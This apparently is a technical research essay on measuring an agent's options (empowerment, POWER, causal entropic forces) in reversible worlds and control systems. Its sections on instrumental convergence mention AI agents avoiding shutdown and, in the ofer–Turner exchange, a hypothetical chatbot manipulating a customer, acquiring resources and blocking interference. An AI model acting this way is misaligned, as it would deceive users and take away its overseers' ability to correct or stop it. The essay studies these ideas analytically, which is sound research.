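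The cube's maximum of twenty turns is also small for so many positions. Hirata (2024), in *Probabilistic estimates of the diameters of the Rubik's Cube groups*, estimates that the greatest distance between positions grows roughly with the logarithm of their number. A world with this property becomes flat early, even without the cube's symmetry.

### Endless tracks

The proof that every move is returnable assumes a finite number of states. For example, two parallel railway tracks could run forever in both directions, with points that let a train change tracks at every position up to a certain spot and none after it. The train moves one position to the right at every step, and the driver has two actions, "stay on this track" and "change tracks if possible". Both are bijections, since each position on each track has exactly one predecessor under either action. Until the train passes the last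 set of points, the driver controls which track it will be on, which is one bit of empowerment. After that, the driver has zero empowerment at any horizon.

So in an infinite world, a measure of options can vary even if no action merges two states. A single absorbing state is still impossible to enter, because it would need two predecessors. But an infinite region can be a trap, like the stretch of track beyond the last points. Something similar happens when a letter burns outdoors on a clear night and some of the light escapes into space. If the universe is unbounded and nothing turns the light back, repeating an action will never retrieve it.

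### How long the way back takes

If the tracks are joined into a loop of L positions with one set of points, the number of states is finite, so every move is returnable. A driver who has just passed the points has no empowerment over any horizon shorter than L steps, and one bit over any longer one. The measure therefore soon becomes flat if L is ten, but if L is a trillion, it becomes flat only at horizons too long to matter to the driver.

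In a world of microstates, the loop can be far longer than that. In a random permutation of N states, the cycle through a given state is equally likely to have any length from 1 to N, so returning to that state takes about N/2 steps on average. Returning to a macrostate is quicker, since any of its microstates will do. A permutation that runs through all N states in a single cycle visits a set of W of them once every N/W steps on average. For the gas that spread from the left half of its box to the whole, N/W is 2^(10^22), the factor by which its region of phase space grew, so the average wait until the molecules are all on the left again is that many steps. Even if each step lasts only a Planck time (about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds), converting the wait to ages of the universe removes only about 61 of that number's 3 × 10^21 digits, so the larger macrostate is effectively absorbing.

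An agent that can choose between actions may do much better, as the cube shows, but with k actions it has only k^n sequences of length n, so some states take at least about log N / log k steps to reach. By 1980, cube researchers had used this kind of count to show that some positions need at least 18 turns. If an agent has two actions and 2^(10^22) microstates to cover, some of them are at least about 10^22 steps away, which would take over 300,000 years at a billion actions per second. This is the best case, since it assumes actions that mix the microstates as thoroughly as turns mix a cube, and the letter's owner has no such actions. Even in that case, for two states 10^22 steps apart, 1 − γ would have to be about 10^(−23) before the bound on their difference in POWER fell to a tenth of the range of rewards.

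### Drift and control

Control theorists use a continuous version of undoing by repetition. They separate a system's drift, its motion when the controller does nothing, from the pushes the controller can add. A satellite that cannot fly backwards along its 90-minute orbit can still return to where it was 10 minutes ago by waiting 80 minutes.

Many drifts are not periodic, but Poincaré's recurrence theorem still applies to them if the drift preserves volume and the system stays in a region of finite volume. Birtea, Puta and Ratiu (2002), in *Controllability of reduced systems*, state that for any set of states in the region with positive volume, and after any length of time, some of the states that started in the set will be in it again at some later moment. Finite volume takes the place of finite N here, and the theorem gives no upper limit on how long the return takes.

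Recurrence alone doesn't guarantee that the controller can steer the system from any state to any other. The drift and the pushes, combined in different orders, must also produce motion in every direction. For example, a car cannot slide sideways into a parking space but can get there by alternating between steering and driving. Birtea and colleagues cite a theorem by Lian, Wang and Fu that, for a recurrent drift, this second condition is both necessary and sufficient. Lobry and Bonnard proved earlier versions that required a stronger form of recurrence.

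The controller must also be able to push both ways, as Caillau, Dell'Elce and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the controllability of nonlinear systems with a periodic drift*. In their counterexample, a point circles around a cylinder while the controller can push it up but never down. The drift is periodic, and the directions of the drift and the push together span the surface, yet the point can never lose height. The upward push is a bijection that preserves volume, but the point cannot return because the cylinder has no top, just as the railway tracks had no end. If a finite length of the cylinder were bent into a ring and its ends joined, the controller could return the point to its earlier height by continuing to push it up.

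Caillau and colleagues' practical interest is in solar sails, which sunlight can push only within a cone of directions pointing away from the Sun. A spacecraft can still use different pushes at different points of its orbit. They prove that if these pushes together cover enough directions, the craft can get from any state to any other. They note that the theorem does not estimate how long this takes, and that the craft may travel arbitrarily far on the way. They also prove a local version, in which the craft can reach any orbit close to its present one within a single revolution.

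### Can anything be optimized?

Alex Altair, who wrote *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, concluded in a comment that long-term optimization is impossible in a finite, reversible world. His premise was that such a world visits all accessible states equally often, which is true of a system that follows a single permutation.

Such a system passes through each state of its cycle once before starting again, so in the long run it spends the same share of time in each. If some states carry a reward, the long-run average reward is the average over the cycle.

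The objection that an optimizer could choose the initial state is also correct if there is more than one cycle. Suppose the rule swaps state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, and only state 3 carries a reward. Starting in 3 or 4 earns the reward half the time, and starting in 1 or 2 never earns it. But something outside the rule has to choose the initial state before the rule starts. A cycle can also be so long that equal visits to its states have no bearing on any period of interest.

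Another commenter points out that the post relies on a definition of optimization as a pattern that persists through disturbances and evolves towards a small set of states. On this definition, Altair's conclusion holds in the short term too. A permutation sends any thousand states to a thousand different states, so it can never map them into a set of ten.

These limits don't apply to an outside agent, because it can switch between permutations. In the four-state world, an agent that prefers states 3 and 4 can alternate between them forever by taking action a in state 3 and action b in state 4. If it starts in 1 or 2, it gets there within two steps by taking a. Its long-run visits are therefore unequal, and all four starting states lead to the same two states. As with the agent on the line of squares, the merging comes from the agent's rule for choosing between bijections, since it arrives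 in state 3 both from state 2, by action a, and from state 4, by action b. If the agent and the four-state world together evolved one-to-one, the agent's own state would have to differ between those two histories, because the world is in state 3 in both.

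## When the agent's choice is part of the closed system

The agent in the four-state world stood outside it, and nothing in that world determined whether it took action a or action b. But the letter's owner is inside the sealed room with the letter and the match. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the room's complete microstate, which includes the state of her brain, fixes what she will do.

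Let F be the law that takes each microstate of the room to the next. From a microstate x, the room can only pass through F(x), F(F(x)) and so on. The number of states reachable in n steps is therefore 1 for every x and every n, and empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. To calculate POWER, let each microstate's reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Every later step then has an expected reward of 1/2, and there are no alternatives to choose between, so POWER is 1/2 everywhere, the same as at shutdown in the eight-state graph.

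This result requires only determinism, so the count would still be 1 if F merged states. Random laws would allow more than one future, but the owner would have no control over which one occurred.

### Possibilities at the agent's own level

Philosophers know this as the problem of free will in a deterministic world. Determinism means that only one future is physically possible, given the full physical history so far. Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that the usual argument needs a further assumption to conclude that the agent has only one course of action: every course of action open to an agent must also be physically possible given that history. List rejects this assumption. He thinks we should work out what an agent can do from our best theories of agency, such as psychology and decision theory, which describe people by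 their beliefs, desires and surroundings rather than by their molecules.

His model has a physical level and an agential level. A function σ maps each physical state to an "agential state", which describes the agent and her large-scale surroundings. Many physical states can share one agential state, so σ is a coarse-graining and the agential states are macrostates. Applying σ at every moment turns a physical history into an agential one. An action is possible for the agent at time t if she performs it in some agential history that matches the actual one up to t.

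Physical histories in this model never branch, but agential histories can. Suppose that two microstates, x₁ and x₂, both amount to "the owner is at her desk, looking at the letter", and that their agential histories are the same up to now. From x₁ she goes on to post the letter, and from x₂ she burns it, so the agential history forks at this point. Once the letter has burned, practically every microstate of the room leads to a future in which it is still ash, and the fork is gone. At the agential level, then, the owner does have fewer options after the letter burns.

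*Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) poses the problem for agency in general, asking how anyone can control their choices in a deterministic universe. List's main reason for taking agential possibilities seriously is that theories of agency need them. Decision theory and game theory give each agent a set of available actions, and adding an action to the set can change what the theory predicts even if nobody takes it. He also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", on which the word always means "can, in view of" something. A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of her bank balance. List accepts that his view would be wrong if psychology turned out to be deterministic.

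Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, agree that the model is consistent but ask what the extra possibilities amount to. If the possibilities mean only that the agent cannot tell x₁ from x₂, the fork is just her ignorance, since one branch was always going to happen. If they mean instead that she can bring about either branch, then when the room is in x₁, burning the letter would require her to make x₁ lead where x₂ leads, exchange the pasts of two later states, or jump from x₁ to x₂. Galeazzi and Rendsvig find none of these abilities credible.

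Galeazzi and Rendsvig rule out making two histories merge because, they say, List's determinism gives every state a unique past. List's definition allows two histories that start differently to reach the same state later. But reversible laws do give every state a unique past, so the objection holds in the sealed room.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) makes the same objection with a video game. Two different strings of code could underlie what the player sees, each leading to a different next scene. Both scenes seem open to the player, but the code actually running leads to only one. A player who learned this would be right to conclude that there was no real alternative. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) combines the physical and agential levels in a probabilistic model and derives from physical determinism that the agent cannot do otherwise at the agential level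 either.

The objection is strong against List's account of free will, but we can measure options without answering it. An engineer can work out what each position of a switch would do, even though the switch is in only one position and something put it there. Similarly, we can ask what would follow from each choice the owner might make without claiming that she could choose differently in exactly the microstate she is in.

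The more serious difficulty for a measure of power is that List's definition is too broad. Before a spin of the roulette wheel, the gambler's agential state is compatible with all 37 results, so all 37 are possible in List's sense. In a footnote, List considers a stricter definition, suggested by David Storrs-Fox, which also requires that the agent would succeed if they tried. He sets this complication aside for simplicity, but it is essential to a measure of power, which is meant to capture the difference between what might happen and what the agent can bring about. Isolating that difference requires varying the agent's choice while holding everything else fixed.

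### Varying only the choice

The choice register is the part of the closed system whose content determines what the agent does. In a robot it might be a few memory cells, and in the owner it would be some pattern of activity in her brain. We can write the total microstate as (c, r), where c is the register's content, which has N possible values, and r is the state of everything else. We can then count the futures by holding r fixed and setting c to each of its N values in turn.

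There are always exactly N, whatever r is. Let F_t be the map from the total microstate at the start to the total microstate t steps later. It is a chain of t bijections, so it is a bijection itself, even if the law changes from step to step. The starting microstates

$$(1,r),\ (2,r),\ \dots,\ (N,r)$$

are all different, because their registers differ. A bijection never sends two states to the same place, so

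$$F_t(1,r),\ F_t(2,r),\ \dots,\ F_t(N,r)$$

are also all different, at every t. Each starting microstate has only one future, so there are N futures, and no two of them are ever in the same state at the same time.

If the agent's "sensor" registers the complete microstate, its empowerment is therefore log₂ N bits at every horizon. An outside agent could still have less empowerment in some states than in others, like the driver on the endless railway tracks, who lost her one bit of control after the last set of points. If the driver and her cab are part of the system, the bit never disappears. Past the last points, pulling the lever doesn't affect the train, but it does change the lever's position, and the complete microstate preserves that difference forever.

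The same proof applies if the owner dies in the fire, because N different patterns in her brain become N different arrangements of smoke and ash. It also applies if the register controls nothing. A pebble that could lie on any of eight squares has eight total futures, so by this count it has three bits of empowerment, as much as a robot with eight available actions. Counting options in total microstates therefore measures only the size of the register.

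The same holds in quantum mechanics if the N contents are perfectly distinguishable states of the register, since unitary evolution preserves distinguishability.

Under a coarser description, several of the N total futures may look the same, so the number of distinct outcomes can be anything from 1 to N. This number varies between agents only because the description preserves more of the differences between futures for some agents than for others.

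### Three bits, alive or dead

A system of seven bits is enough to show this. One is an "alive" bit a, three are choice bits c, and three are world bits w. The law leaves a and c as they are and changes w as follows:

$$w \mapsto \begin{cases} w \oplus c & \text{if } a = 1,\\ w & \text{if } a = 0.\end{cases}$$

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which flips each world bit whose matching choice bit is 1. If the world bits are 101 and the choice bits are 011, the new world bits are 110. Applying the law a second time flips the same bits back, so the law is its own inverse and therefore a bijection on the system's 128 microstates. Suppose the law acts once and nothing changes afterwards.

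The agent can set the choice bits in eight ways. If it is alive, each setting produces a different pattern of world bits. If it is dead, the world bits stay at 101 whatever the choice bits are.

| | Alive (a = 1) | Dead (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total futures | 8 | 8 |
| Empowerment over the total microstate | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Patterns of world bits | 8 | 1 |
| Empowerment over the world bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

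The dead agent's eight futures differ only in the choice bits, which no longer affect the world bits. An injured agent with one choice bit still connected would also have eight futures, but it could produce only two patterns of world bits, which gives it one bit.

POWER depends on the description in the same way. Suppose a patient agent sets the choice bits to suit its reward function, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If every total microstate has its own reward, the agent gets the highest of eight rewards whether it is alive or dead, so its POWER is 8/9 in both cases. If rewards depend only on the world bits, POWER is still 8/9 for the living agent but 1/2 for the dead one.

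A reversible law can also kill the agent, as long as something else changes to record the death. For example, a law could swap the agent's alive bit with a bit in the surroundings. If the alive bit is 1 and the outside bit is 0, the swap kills the agent and moves the 1 into the surroundings. Swapping again would revive the agent, so death is not an absorbing state of the whole system. But if the surroundings are large and the 1 moves on through them, the agent may stay dead for a very long time.

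### The action log

A commenter who goes by ofer raised a closely related problem in an online exchange with Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One can add a log of all past actions to the state of any model. A student might record every action in a blog that nobody reads, for instance, and the modeller might include the blog's content in the state.
2. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because the logs differ. Drawn as a graph, the states form a tree, in which paths split but never rejoin.
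3. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the tree has a constant branching factor, meaning that every state has the same number of successors.
4. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER depends only on the shape of the tree ahead. That shape is the same from every state, so POWER is equal everywhere.
5. A sufficiently detailed state contains such a log already. If it lists the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, it will include traces of everything the agent has done.

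ofer concluded that in very detailed models, POWER with independent rewards does not match the intuitive idea of power. An unread blog should make no difference to how powerful the student is.

The fourth step needs a small correction. It is correct for a tree that goes on forever, but ofer also applied it to finite trees in which the agent stays in the last state it reaches. In those trees, POWER is equal only between states at the same depth. For example, if a tree splits in two and then in two again, a patient agent with uniform rewards has POWER of 4/5 at the root, 2/3 after one step and 1/2 at the end. This is still enough for ofer's purpose, because an agent deciding what to do next compares states at the same depth, and none of its actions leads to more POWER than any other.

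### Can the past actions be recovered?

ofer also remarked that any deterministic, time-reversible environment meets the condition, except where several actions cause the same transition. If that were right, physical reversibility would make POWER flat without anyone adding a log. But the condition is that the whole sequence of past actions can be worked out from the present state, and bijective actions don't guarantee this.

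If an action is a bijection, anyone who knows the present state and the last action can work out the previous state. Without knowing the action, they have one candidate for the previous state for each action the agent could have taken. On a grid, going up and then right leads to the same square as going right and then up. Both actions are bijections, and no two actions produce the same transition, so ofer's exception doesn't cover this case. On a Rubik's Cube, the 18 × 18 = 324 sequences of two turns lead to only 262 positions.

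In a finite world with an outside agent, the condition must eventually fail. If the world has N states and the agent has k ≥ 2 actions, there are kⁿ sequences of n actions, so once kⁿ exceeds N, two sequences must end in the same state. For the cube, this count alone guarantees a collision by the sixteenth turn. A complete log of n actions takes n log₂ k bits, so a finite world eventually runs out of room for it.

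An infinite world can have enough room for the branching to continue forever. For example, a head could move along an endless tape of numbers, all initially zero. Each action adds its own number to the cell under the head and then moves the head one cell to the right. Every action is a bijection, because moving the head back and subtracting the number undoes it. The branching never stops because the tape records everything the agent has done.

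ofer's remark is also true of a closed system that contains the agent. Running the law backwards from the present microstate recovers every earlier content of the choice register, and with it every past action. But a closed system doesn't have an endless tree of futures. A register with N contents gives N futures at every horizon, so an agent that is to have k new options at each of n steps must start with a register of at least kⁿ contents, like a script for the whole period. These futures are separate from the start. They form a tree only in a description that leaves out the part of the script the agent has not yet reached, much as List's histories fork only at the agential level.

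An endless tree therefore requires someone to keep adding new choices from outside the system. In ofer's example, the agent's chosen text appears in the world by magic at every step. ofer imagined this to avoid the question of what happens when the computer running the agent breaks down.

### Turner's replies

Turner accepted that POWER is equal in such a tree, but not that this counts against POWER. One of his replies was that adding a log doesn't change what the agent wants. If the agent's goals in the original world tend to favour avoiding shutdown, the same goals carried over to the larger model don't depend on the log and still favour avoiding shutdown. POWER becomes equal only if one draws a separate reward for every combination of world and log. An agent with such a reward function cares about the content of the log as much as about anything else, and would have no general reason to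 stay alive. Turner expected the goals people might give an agent to be far more structured than this, and both of them considered giving simpler goals more weight.

In the seven-bit system, the dead agent's POWER is 8/9 if the goals depend on the settings of the disconnected choice bits, and 1/2 if they don't.

Turner also objected that the log was unlike any ordinary part of the world, because by assumption it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up. A dead agent could not influence a security camera's recording, so the usual reasons to avoid death would apply. In reply, ofer imagined the agent's actuators, the parts it acts with, shut in a box and unable to affect anything outside. If the box is a tiny part of the world, the agent is effectively dead, but its choices still affect the total state.

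The dead agent's choice bits are a box of this kind. The conservation proof shows that a reversible closed system must preserve any difference in the register, so the lasting record is not as supernatural as Turner suggested. But preserving a difference inside the box gives the agent no influence over anything outside it, and power ordinarily means that kind of influence.

Another of ofer's examples was a sales chatbot whose state consists of all the text in the conversation so far. If this includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, POWER is constant. Turner agreed and saw nothing wrong with this, since nothing in that model can limit the chatbot's ability to produce text, so it has no power to gain or lose. ofer replied that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer, acquire resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered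 that this describes a different model, one in which the rest of the world matters and someone can switch the chatbot off. The tree is then no longer regular, and POWER varies between states. ofer had already granted that the argument doesn't apply to environments where the agent can lose its influence.

The two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about which models matter. Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's own encoding of states and actions determines which model applies.

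### Goals about actions and goals about outcomes

Turner also worked out how the kind of goal affects instrumental convergence, the tendency of many goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying alive. His example is an agent that looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control.

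With four pixels and ten steps, an agent that survives the first step has nine flips left and so 4⁹ = 262,144 possible sequences of observations, while an agent that dies has only one. If we shuffle the values that a utility function assigns to sequences of observations, dying is the better choice only when the sequence that follows death gets a higher value than all 262,144 others. For any utility function, this happens in at most one in 262,145 of the shuffled versions.

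Suppose instead that utility depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. The dead agent can still attempt 4⁹ different sequences of flips, and although they all produce the same observations, each now counts as a different history. Survival and death therefore lead to equally many histories. Swapping the utilities of the two sets of histories turns any utility function that favours survival into one that favours death, and vice versa, so no majority of utility functions favours either choice. Instrumental convergence disappears. Turner writes that optimal behaviour would then tend to look like random twitching.

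A goal that depends only on where the agent ends up lies in between. Each step flips exactly one pixel, so after ten steps only eight of the sixteen images are possible, and the survivor can choose among them.

| Utility depends on | Outcomes if dead | Outcomes if alive | Shuffled versions for which surviving is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| All observations | 1 | 262,144 | At least 262,144/262,145 |
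| All actions and observations | 262,144 | 262,144 | As many as for dying |

Turner later judged these results correct but irrelevant in practice, because trained agents do not follow optimal policies and do not simply adopt their reward functions as goals. This objection concerns predicting behaviour and does not affect the counts in the table.

Turner writes that if the dynamics are time-reversible and the agent observes the full state, then each sequence of actions leads to its own state of the world, which is essentially the case in the last row. As with ofer's remark, this holds only if the state records the actions, which a grid of squares does not. Turner adds that reversibility is not enough if the agent cannot observe everything. In the seven-bit system, an agent that sees only the world bits, and has goals only about what it sees, can obtain eight outcomes while its alive bit is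 1 but only one when it is 0, even though the law is a bijection throughout.

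## Continuous systems and the role of finite resolution

Unlike the 128 microstates of the seven-bit system, the positions on a desk cannot all be listed. Suppose the letter's owner can slide her letter to any point along a one-metre desk, and a neighbour can slide his to any point along a ten-centimetre shelf. Both can reach infinitely many positions. Multiplying distances along the shelf by ten matches its positions one-to-one with those on the desk, so the two infinities are the same size and counting positions gives the desk no advantage.

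A finite count requires a resolution ε, the smallest difference that counts. At a resolution of one millimetre, the owner can choose among 1,000 positions and the neighbour among 100, giving them 9.97 and 6.64 bits of empowerment. At one micrometre, they have 19.93 and 16.61 bits. The owner leads by log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits at both resolutions, but the totals grow without limit as ε shrinks, so her lead becomes a negligible share of them. Noise limits the resolution in much the same way, since a sensor whose readings vary by a millimetre can hardly distinguish two positions a micrometre apart.

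### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band contracts because its molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this an entropic force, a push towards macrostates with higher entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied the idea to futures. They treat each path that a system might take over the next τ seconds as a microstate, and group the paths by their starting state x₀. The causal path entropy of x₀ measures how diverse its random futures are:

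$$S_c(x_0,\tau) = -k \int \Pr(\text{path} \mid x_0)\, \ln \Pr(\text{path} \mid x_0)\; d(\text{path}).$$

The causal entropic force is then

$$F = T_c\, \nabla S_c,$$

where the constant T_c sets its strength. It pushes the system towards starting states with more diverse futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that it vanishes if the dynamics are the same at every location, if τ shrinks to zero, or if the system and its environment are deterministic.

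They simulated the force in four mechanical systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart carrying a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart. In a puzzle modelled on animal tool-use tests, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In a puzzle about cooperation, two discs in separate compartments pulled the two handles of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough compared with the system's own energies, and when τ was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole needs to swing through a semicircle.

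Causal path entropy differs from empowerment because it includes randomness that nobody controls. A roulette wheel adds to it with every spin.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, argued that the force in these examples should be zero. In one dimension and discrete time, the argument concerns a system that drifts and receives a random Gaussian kick at each step:

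$$x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\nu).$$

Each step depends only on the current state, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the path entropy becomes a sum of per-step entropies:

$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_t)\big], \qquad s(x) = \tfrac12 \log\big(2\pi e\,\nu(x)\big).$$

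Here s(x) is the entropy of the next state, given that the system is now at x. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width, which is set by the noise, because the drift f only moves the centre. If ν is the same everywhere, every step contributes the same amount, and the total is (T/2) log(2πeν) from any starting state. The gradient of the total is therefore zero, which makes the force zero.

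The entropy of the whole path can be the same from the top of a ridge as from the bottom of a valley, even though futures spread out faster from the ridge. Suppose that the drift doubles the distance from the top of the ridge at each step but halves the distance from the bottom of the valley, and that the kicks have variance 1. After two steps, the variance of the position is 5 on the ridge and 1.25 in the valley, so the entropy of the final position is exactly one bit higher on the ridge. The entropy of the whole path is 4.09 bits in both places, because someone who sees the whole path can subtract the drift and recover both kicks, which are equally random everywhere.

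The cancellation resembles the conservation proof for the choice register, in which each value of the register led to a different future. Here, each sequence of kicks from a given start leads to a different path. But the path entropy is the same from every start because the noise is uniform, and this doesn't require laws that conserve information. With f(x) = −x, the drift erases the past completely by sending every state to zero before each kick, yet the path entropy still doesn't depend on the start.

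The path entropy also depends on the time step. Each kick's variance is proportional to the step length dt, so as dt shrinks, the entropy per step falls without limit while the number of steps grows, and the total diverges. Kappen notes that one could instead use the relative entropy between the actual paths and those under some reference drift. This stays finite in continuous time and can vary with the starting state, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference drift.

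### Walls and hidden variables

Kappen allows two exceptions. If the walls absorb whatever hits them, a path that reaches a wall contributes no further entropy, so starting states far from the walls have an advantage. But the walls in the published examples are elastic, and Kappen treats a bouncing path as the mirror image of one that meets no wall and assigns both the same entropy. This is correct if the path records momentum as well as position, because an elastic bounce is a bijection on position-momentum pairs.

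The other exception arises when the path leaves out some variables. The remaining variables might not form a Markov process, and if they don't, the entropy no longer splits into the same sum. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole.

The original derivation is relevant to both exceptions. Wissner-Gross and Freer average over everything the environment might do, so the path leaves out the environment's state. But their heat bath delivers an independent kick in each period, so they can still write the path's probability as a Markov chain, and leaving out the bath does not by itself avoid the objection. They also give probability zero to any path that leaves the allowed region, rather than letting it bounce back. Near an edge, this cuts off part of the Gaussian, which lowers the entropy there and produces an inward force.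 This could explain why the particle moved to the centre, but the cause would then be the boundary, not the dynamics inside the box.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply, and later work supports Kappen's central step. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) also derives that when random fluctuations are the same size in every state, that size determines the entropy of paths. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), simulated individuals form flocks when they maximise the path entropy of what they would see around them. Kappen's second exception can apply here because a visual scene leaves out much of the underlying state.

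*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure that is additive by design. Its agent maximises the discounted entropy of its own actions, plus a weighted term for the randomness of the resulting transitions. If only action entropy counts and every state offers k actions, each state is worth ln k/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the agent walks at random, as in ofer's regular tree. State values differ once some states are dead ends. In a grid of four rooms, an agent that died when it ran out of energy wandered widely when its energy was high and headed almost straight for food when its energy was low. When one room moved the agent at random regardless of its action, agents that also valued random transitions could be drawn to that room, depending on γ.

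### Stretching at constant volume

Empowerment excludes uncontrolled noise, but it can still become flat because volume is conserved. Suppose an agent can nudge a system in two directions, with Gaussian nudges of variance p in each. In one place, the dynamics leave the nudges unchanged. In another, they stretch one direction by a factor of 10 and squeeze the other to a tenth, which preserves area, as Liouville's theorem requires. The sensor then adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each reading.

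A Gaussian channel carries ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance) bits. Stretching by 10 multiplies the signal's variance by 100, so the two capacities are

$$C_{\text{stretched}} = \tfrac12\log_2(1+100p) + \tfrac12\log_2(1+0.01p), \qquad C_{\text{plain}} = \log_2(1+p).$$

| p | Stretched (bits) | Plain (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3.34 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
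| 100 | 7.14 | 6.66 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 19.93 | 0.00007 |

For nudges of a fixed size, raising p from 1 to 1,000,000 means making the sensor a thousand times finer, and the advantage of stretching then disappears. At high resolution, the capacity is roughly the logarithm of the number of sensor-sized cells that fit into the region the agent can reach, and stretching doesn't change the region's area. At low resolution, stretching helps because the region crosses many more cells in the stretched direction, while the squeezed direction is already thinner than a cell, so squeezing it further loses almost no capacity.

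Assuming equal nudges in both directions is a simplification. An agent with the same total power could put more of it into the stretched direction, raising the capacity from 3.34 to 3.83 bits at p = 1 and from 7.14 to 7.23 bits at p = 100. At p = 1,000,000, the capacity would remain 19.93 bits.

The agent must also be able to push in both directions. If it can push only along the stretched one, its advantage approaches log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits as the sensor improves, as with the desk and the shelf. This is possible because Liouville's theorem conserves volume in the whole phase space, but not length along a single line.

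### Balancing a pendulum

A small disturbance to a system grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λt), where λ is a Lyapunov exponent. A system has one exponent for each dimension, and they sum to zero if the dynamics conserve volume. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) uses these exponents to connect empowerment with causal entropic forces.

They assume that the actions and the noise are small, so that each action shifts later states in proportion to its size. A matrix of these effects then describes a Gaussian channel like the one above, but with as many dimensions as the problem needs. In natural units, the capacity is

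$$C = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\ \tfrac12 \sum_i \ln(1+\rho_i\sigma_i),$$

where P is the agent's total power, σ_i is the part it spends on direction i, and ρ_i is the amplification of that part by the dynamics. Including all the actions and only the final state gives ordinary empowerment. A single action and a state long afterwards give what Tiomkin and colleagues call controlled Lyapunov exponents, which are the growth rates of only those disturbances that the agent can cause. A single action and the whole trajectory after it give a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, which leaves out uncontrolled randomness.

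They tested all three on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. The motor could apply at most 1 newton metre of torque, about a tenth of what was needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The agent received no reward and looked only half a second ahead, always choosing the torque that led to the highest value of its measure. It swung the pendulum back and forth, got it upright after 10 to 13 seconds, and kept it there with very small torques. An agent using empowerment also balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

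A frictionless pendulum conserves phase-space volume whether it hangs or stands upright. Near the bottom, disturbances only oscillate, but near the top, a disturbance grows about 4.8-fold in half a second along one direction and shrinks by the same factor along another. The upright pendulum is therefore a physical example of the stretched channel, and its advantage depends on the sensor. Tiomkin and colleagues add observation noise to the final state and say that this noise effectively sets the resolution. In the 2022 preprint, they call the noise essential for comparing states, because the dynamics amplify random torques in the same way as the agent's own.

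Removing the observation noise shows why. Suppose the sensor is perfect and each time step adds a random torque of variance ν. The dynamics amplify this torque and the agent's torque equally, so the ratio between them is the same at the top and at the bottom. In the linear approximation, empowerment is log₂(1 + P/2ν) bits in both positions, so the agent has no reason to swing the pendulum up. Without the random torque, both values grow without limit as the sensor improves, but the upright value stays about half a bit higher because a single motor cannot push angle and speed independently at each moment.

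*Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) avoids observation noise by adding up only the positive Lyapunov exponents. This sum is 3.32 bits per step for the stretched channel and zero for the plain one, although all the exponents together sum to zero in both. The paper's agent scored at least 0.93 on four systems, on a scale from 0 (hanging) to 1 (fully upright). Empowerment matched it on the cart and pole, but scored 0.54 on a double pendulum with its motor at the base, 0.34 on a triple pendulum and 0.40 on a humanoid figure hung by its feet. The paper's agent also kept a ball away from the walls of a box, where each impact halved the ball's speed. Such impacts shrink disturbances and do not conserve volume.

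### Empowerment per joule

A comparison between two states means little unless it states the resolution, because the resolution can create or remove a difference between them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) requires comparisons to state it. The paper notes that empowerment may become infinite in an ideal, noiseless system with continuous readings, and it defines an ε-resolution empowerment in which the sensor reports only which cell of size ε the reading falls into. A stated model of the sensor's noise can serve instead. In real machines, thermal noise and sensor noise keep the resolution finite.

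They also divide by energy, because an agent with unlimited power could overcome almost any noise. If c(A) is the energy cost of an action sequence and O is the final reading, empowerment per joule is

$$\eta = \sup_{p(a)} \frac{I(A;O)}{\mathbb{E}[c(A)]}.$$

Energy use needs a careful definition, because if waiting counts as using no energy, an agent could appear to control events that would have happened without it. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask for either the total energy used or the extra energy above a stated "do nothing" policy, and prefer that idle consumption be reported separately. They also prefer reporting the highest empowerment available at each energy budget to reporting a single ratio. As a benchmark for repeated operation at room temperature, they suggest 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, which is far beyond present hardware.

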